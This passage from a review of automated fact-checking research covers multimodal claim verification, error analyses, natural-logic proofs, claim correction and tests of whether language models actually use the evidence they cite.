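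Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVerImaTeC*, extended the group's approach to 1,297 real claims that combine text and images. Checking such a claim may involve finding out where a photograph first appeared as well as whether the caption is true. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report six final entries, all above the baseline of 0.1136. HUMANE won with 0.5455 using Gemini 2.5 Pro, ahead of a team that scored 0.5369 using Gemini 3 Pro. The required evidence score was only 0.3, so these results are not comparable with those for text.

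The HUMANE team scored 0.73 on the 22 test claims published after its model's training data ended and 0.53 on the 330 earlier ones. Its result therefore doesn't obviously depend on the model remembering its training data, although 22 claims are too few for a firm conclusion. The automatic evidence score is a bigger concern. Its correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters, and for HUMANE's evidence it was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, which people often found sufficient even where the reference included an image.

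### Where the errors arise

A fact-checking system can reach a wrong verdict because it lacks evidence or because it misreads the evidence it found. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) at the University of Ostrava separated these causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, using Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. They tested 293 claims, including 100 from AVeriTeC that they checked in two ways. In the easy condition, the system searched only the annotators' questions and answers for that claim. In the hard condition, it searched the full collection of archived web pages.

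In the easy condition, the model received the complete evidence for 99 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, but the final verdict was right for only 65. Labelling every claim as refuted would have given 66 correct verdicts. Most of the errors therefore arose after the search. In four cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, like the Connery letter, but the verdict was "not enough information" because nothing in the evidence addressed the event itself.

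The researchers' safeguards caused other errors. They had written rules that replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the cited passages didn't seem to justify it, and these rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. One rule, meant for claims about what somebody said, blocked the verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

With the full collections, accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims fell from 65% to 36%. Of the 99 claims for which the annotators had cited web pages, only 39 had all their cited pages in the collections, and only six had all of them reach the model. Even among the 39, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. Poor retrieval probably explains much of the loss, but the model also had to read raw web pages instead of the annotators' short answers, and the study can't separate the two effects.

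More elaborate search helped little. On the full AVeriTeC collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system got 36% right with a single search. It got 34% when it checked after each search whether the evidence was sufficient, 37% when it planned its questions in advance, and 42% when an agent chose the searches. The agent used almost 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, and the 95% interval for its six-point gain ran from −3 to +15 points. A stronger model might use the extra searches better. The researchers had also used these claims while developing the system, so they describe their negative findings as exploratory.

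### Larger models and more roles

The same team (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) then removed search in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, giving every system the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. The evidence mixed the annotators' answers with answers written for other claims. They compared single models with a vote and with a "Tribunal", in which two roles propose quotations for or against the claim and a third judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help. A program then derives the verdict or abstains.

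| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One 9-billion-parameter model | 186 |
| One 27-billion-parameter model | 156 |
| Five votes by the smaller model | 196 |
| Tribunal alone, six versions | 153 to 164 |
| Smaller model, overruled when its Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The larger model scored lower because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93 for the smaller model. Its other verdicts (supported, refuted or conflicting) were right slightly more often, at 81% against 75%. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the larger one did not. A cautious editor might prefer the larger model's answer, though it is scored as an error on the benchmark.

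This result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at checking claims, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt on the smaller model, compressed all the models and switched off their written reasoning. Training on the dataset's own verdicts may also reduce the disagreement over standards. Yoon and colleagues trained models this way, and a compressed 32-billion-parameter model got 69.2% of development verdicts right, compared with 67.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Extra roles brought no clear advantage over asking the same model five times, which used similar resources. The Tribunal records quotations that a reader can inspect, but the study did not test whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

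### The case that AI-first checking already works

In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion from practice. He let an AI agent check 82 photos from the social network X overnight and found the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies on the shelf and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not go on sale until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

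This example shows that an agent can find decisive evidence that most people would miss. It doesn't show how often the agent is wrong, because Caulfield gives no error rate and chose which checks to print. He says the output still needs human validation, and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

Caulfield's experience is compatible with the low scores on AVeriTeC. His agent could search the live web and reuse old fact-checks, which he considers a normal and valuable part of the job, whereas AVeriTeC's organisers try to keep fact-checks of the same claim out of the evidence. The 2025 competition also restricted teams to small models and gave no credit for a correct verdict if the evidence differed too much from the reference. An agent that falls short of that standard can still save a fact-checker hours if checking its work takes less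 time than doing the work by hand. Caulfield reports that it does, but neither his post nor the competitions measured the time spent checking or the errors that remained afterwards.

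## What a verdict based on evidence can guarantee

Most systems in the AVeriTeC competitions give a verdict and some evidence, but a reader can't see how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. A model can write an explanation, but it may describe reasoning that the model never used. A faithful justification shows the reasoning the system used to reach its verdict. Vlachos's group has built several systems that aim to provide one by deriving each verdict from a written proof. The claims these systems check come from people.

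### Proofs in natural logic

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a language model to write proofs for FEVER claims. The model splits the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team" into two phrases and pairs each with a phrase from Wikipedia. "Southampton F.C." is paired with the same name, and "is a soccer team" with "is a professional association football club". The model then assigns each pair one of six relations from natural logic. The names are equivalent, and being a professional football club entails being a soccer team.

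A fixed set of rules turns the relations into a verdict without using a language model. The rules start at "supported" and process the relations from left to right. This table shows where each relation leads from "supported". The reverse entailment example is invented.

| Relation | Meaning | Claim / evidence | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same | "Prague Castle" / "Prague Castle" | Supported |
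| Forward entailment | The claim's phrase follows from the evidence's | "soccer team" / "professional association football club" | Supported |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence's phrase is more general | "soccer team" / "sports team" | Not enough info |
| Negation | Exactly one phrase applies | "is a short story" / "is not a short story" | Refuted |
| Alternation | At most one phrase applies | "is a short story" / "is a novel" | Refuted |
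| Independence | The phrases are unrelated | "feeds" / "attracting" | Not enough info |

The Southampton proof consists of an equivalence and a forward entailment, so the claim is supported. The claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually" is labelled "not enough info" because the evidence is about attracting visitors, and one independent pair is enough to rule out both "supported" and "refuted". If a proof has reached "refuted", a second negation returns it to "supported", as in ordinary double negation, while a second alternation takes it to "not enough info".

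The best version of ProoFVer got 79.47% of FEVER's test labels right, the highest accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time. The proofs also helped people follow the system. Volunteers who knew nothing about natural logic predicted its verdicts correctly 81.67% of the time when shown a proof, compared with 69.44% when shown only the retrieved sentences.

### Language models that assign the relations

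ProoFVer needed about 145,000 training proofs, which Krishna and colleagues generated automatically with the help of dictionaries and databases. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) used 32 proofs written by hand. The system asks a language model yes/no questions about each pair, such as whether "was incapable of writing" is a negation of "She also wrote four books", and chooses the relation for which the model answers yes most confidently. It got 64.0% of FEVER verdicts right, against 36.2% for ProoFVer trained on the same 32 proofs. A stronger model, Flan-T5, raised the figure to 70.3%, still below the 78.5% of the fully trained ProoFVer.

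QA-NatVer's proofs were more accurate, however. On 20 claims for which both systems gave the same verdict, human annotators judged 87.8% of its relations correct, compared with 63.4% for the fully trained ProoFVer. ProoFVer assigned a wrong relation to about 16% of pairs in which the two phrases were identical. Aly and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its noisy training proofs.

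Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, used no training proofs. In their method, Llama 3 8B splits the claim, finds the matching evidence and answers up to ten questions per relation. The method averaged 59.93% accuracy across four English datasets, 8.96 percentage points higher than QA-NatVer with the same model.

Asking Llama directly for a verdict did slightly better, averaging 62.69%, though it was better on only two of the four datasets and worse on the other two. Strong and colleagues suggest that Llama may have seen some of the datasets in training, which would inflate the scores of its direct verdicts. But Llama also assigns the relations, so earlier exposure could help the proofs too.

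### What a proof secures

The rules guarantee that the verdict follows from the listed relations, so a reader who disagrees with the verdict can look for the step that led to it.

ProoFVer's proofs don't guarantee that the relations in them are right. ProoFVer marked "Hot Right Now is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh" as supported because Wikipedia names DJ Fresh as the artist. The proof had the same relations when "mistakenly" was removed, so the word that made the claim false had no effect. Another claim dated North Vietnam from 1934 to 1940, while the evidence gave 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the start and end years separately and found two alternations, so its verdict was "not enough info" instead of "refuted". Krishna and colleagues say that natural logic can't express such date ranges.

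A proof may also leave out part of what determined the verdict. QA-NatVer builds many candidate proofs and chooses among them partly by prompting the language model for the verdict that suits the whole claim. Without that step, its accuracy falls from 64.0% to 60.3%. The verdict still follows from the chosen proof, but the proof doesn't show why the system chose it over the others.

The zero-shot method has a similar gap. For the claim that *Oliver Twist* appeared before *The Pickwick Papers*, the model pairs "was published before" with the publication dates, 1837 and 1836. It also writes a note that *Oliver Twist* came later, and the system searches this note for keywords to restrict which relations it can choose. The note contains the decisive comparison but isn't part of the proof. Leaving out such notes lowers average accuracy by 6.78 points. The proofs are therefore less complete as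 justifications than the word "faithful" suggests.

A proof also cannot show that the evidence is true. If Wikipedia were wrong about Southampton, the steps would be the same. Both QA-NatVer's developers and Strong and colleagues warn users not to confuse an explainable verdict with a correct one.

### Rewriting the claim

A system can also rewrite a claim into something that the evidence supports. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) does this for false claims. One component blanks out the words that are probably wrong, and a language model fills the gaps using passages from Wikipedia. The result must be intelligible, agree with the evidence and correct the original error. For example, "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe", not "France is a republic", which the evidence also supports but which doesn't correct the error about location.

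Few datasets pair false claims with corrections, so Thorne and Vlachos trained the model to restore blanked-out words in FEVER claims. Human raters examined 200 outputs from each system. The best version trained this way produced text that the evidence supported in 57.9% of cases and a real correction in 40.0% (the paper's introduction gives 24%, which matches a different version). A model trained on actual corrections produced real corrections in 68.9% of cases with evidence chosen by people, but only 48.9% with evidence it retrieved.

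When the evidence didn't name the right broadcaster, the system changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV". The new sentence is true but no longer identifies the broadcaster. In another case, the evidence didn't mention the actor in the claim, so the system blanked out the name of a television show and invented a different one.

*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) objects that this setup can reward a model for a correction its evidence doesn't support. The objection applies to the automatic scores, which compare the output with a reference sentence. It is weaker against the human ratings, because raters could count an output as a correction only if they found it supported.

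Other claims need rewriting because they are ambiguous. Suppose someone claims that a country has abolished the death penalty, but the evidence shows that it did so for ordinary crimes and not for wartime offences. Whether the claim is true depends on what "abolished" means. For *AmbiFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues collected 10,000 claims based on things people wanted to know and annotated 50,000 Wikipedia passages as evidence. They argue that evidence can have conflicting but valid interpretations, and that datasets with one label per claim discourage systems from recognising this.

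Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, propose explaining the ambiguity instead of predicting a disputed label. Their system edits a claim to state an interpretation that the evidence clearly supports, such as "has abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes". They collected 1,501 such revisions, and human evaluators judged the best model's rewriting successful 72% of the time. A successful rewrite shows a reading under which the claim holds, but it doesn't show whether the speaker meant the claim that way.

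### When evidence is wrong, partial or missing

In his slides, Vlachos says that a correct verdict requires correct evidence, and that evaluating the correctness of evidence is "very challenging". The group's Ev2R score doesn't remove this difficulty, because it relies on annotators' evidence, which could itself be wrong. Vlachos lists the trustworthiness of sources as future work.

A verdict based on true evidence can still be misleading. In a University of Cambridge article from 2023, Vlachos gives the example of someone who says "I have never lost a game of chess" but has never played. A system that checked only for defeats would label the statement as supported. AVeriTeC has a label for such cherry-picking, but systems have done badly on that label. Aly and colleagues say that natural logic also has difficulty with cherry-picking.

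Although the group doesn't put it this way, these statements together imply that a proof guarantees its verdict only if the claim has one clear meaning, the evidence is true and leaves out nothing important, and every relation in the proof is correct. The proof's rules can't check any of these conditions.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), another paper led by Glockner, raises the further objection that a system can't refute a new rumour by finding evidence against it if nobody has published any yet.

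AVeriTeC's design partly addresses this objection. Its evidence is supposed to predate the claim, so a system shouldn't be able to rely on a rebuttal published later. Its questions can also cover where a claim came from, so a system could reject the Sean Connery letter without finding a denial from Connery. If the evidence is insufficient, the verdict can be "not enough evidence".

But professional fact-checkers had already investigated every claim in AVeriTeC, so the dataset probably contains too few of the rumours that nobody can yet check. Results on it don't show how a system would handle such rumours.

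### Whether models use the evidence

A model may answer from memory even when it is given good evidence. Three studies from 2026, all by researchers outside Vlachos's group, tested this by removing, altering or withholding evidence. None of them included a natural-logic system.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed it. They work at the University of Sheffield and are not the Deng and Cao of the Cambridge group. A model gives a verdict and cites sentences from a document. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four further rounds. Ideally, the model should switch to "not enough info" once its evidence is gone. Their measure of immediate sensitivity is:

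sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / original accuracy)

After standard training on FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 96.18% but a sensitivity of only 10.75%. It still gave the original correct label for about 86% of claims when the sentences it had cited were removed. Other sentences in the document could sometimes justify the same verdict, so not all of these answers came from memory. Even so, high accuracy is weak evidence that the model's verdicts depended on the sentences it cited.

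Deng and colleagues in Sheffield then trained the same model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, where the right answer was "not enough info". Sensitivity on FEVER rose to 99.06%, and accuracy barely changed, at 95.66%. On Climate-FEVER, a set of real claims about climate change, accuracy was 74.86%, compared with 84.45% after standard training. Some of the higher accuracy after standard training may have come from the model answering from memory, which the new training discourages.

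Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered the evidence instead. Shah took fact-checking articles, removed the sentences that revealed the verdict, then deleted, replaced or falsified parts of the rest. With the original evidence, Llama 3.1 8B got 80.00% of the English claims right. Falsifying details in 70% of the targeted sentences, those closest to the claim, cut accuracy to 16.84%. Only "refuted" counted as correct, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored perfectly.

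Shah treats the fall as a failure, but a model that follows its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes, and the Sheffield test would reward it for doing so. To do well on both tests, a checker would need to abandon a verdict when the evidence for it disappears and recognise evidence it shouldn't trust. Recognising untrustworthy evidence depends on judging sources, which Vlachos left for future work.

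In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts made with and without retrieved evidence. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that were correct.

| Model | Dataset | Claim only | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AVeriTeC | 31.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AVeriTeC | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ClimateCheck | 52.6 | 28.2 |
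| Llama 3.1 70B | ClimateCheck | 53.9 | 34.5 |

Evidence helped on AVeriTeC but hurt on ClimateCheck, where systems must match informal social media posts to scientific abstracts. Poor retrieval is a likely reason, since replacing the retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets tested. Many answers can also be predicted from the wording of the claims. A simple classifier given only the words of each ClimateCheck claim got 60.2% right, while CTU AIC, the winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, got 39.7% with its own retrieved evidence.

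### Who the tools are for

A system that can't guarantee a true verdict may still be useful, depending on who uses it and what they do with the output. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023), Vlachos and his colleagues asked why, how and for whom researchers build such tools. In his slides, Vlachos also warns against "white hat bias", the tendency to judge work less critically because it serves a good cause.

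Chamoun and colleagues in the group reported in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (2025) that the field had shifted towards assisting human fact-checkers. Proofs suit that use because a fact-checker can inspect a doubtful step before publishing. The group's PledgeTracker (2025) monitors whether pledges are fulfilled. Nobody can know that when a pledge is made, so an up-to-date record of the evidence may be more useful to a fact-checker than an early verdict.

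Vlachos doubts that a verdict is always the best way to help the public. He told the University of Cambridge that engaging with people and learning why they think as they do is likely to counter misinformation better than "simply arguing that their claims are wrong". He and his colleagues built a chatbot that discussed veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination with volunteers. Afterwards, participants were more willing to accept that people on the other side had good reasons for their views. This is a measure of open-mindedness, which can increase without anyone giving up a false belief.

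The group's work on discussion between people gives more direct evidence about accuracy. In 500 small groups solving a logic puzzle, the share of correct answers rose from 11% before discussion to 33% afterwards. In 43.8% of the groups that found the solution, no member had chosen it at the start. The puzzle had one provable answer and no political stakes, so discussion may help less in disputes over vaccines or immigration.
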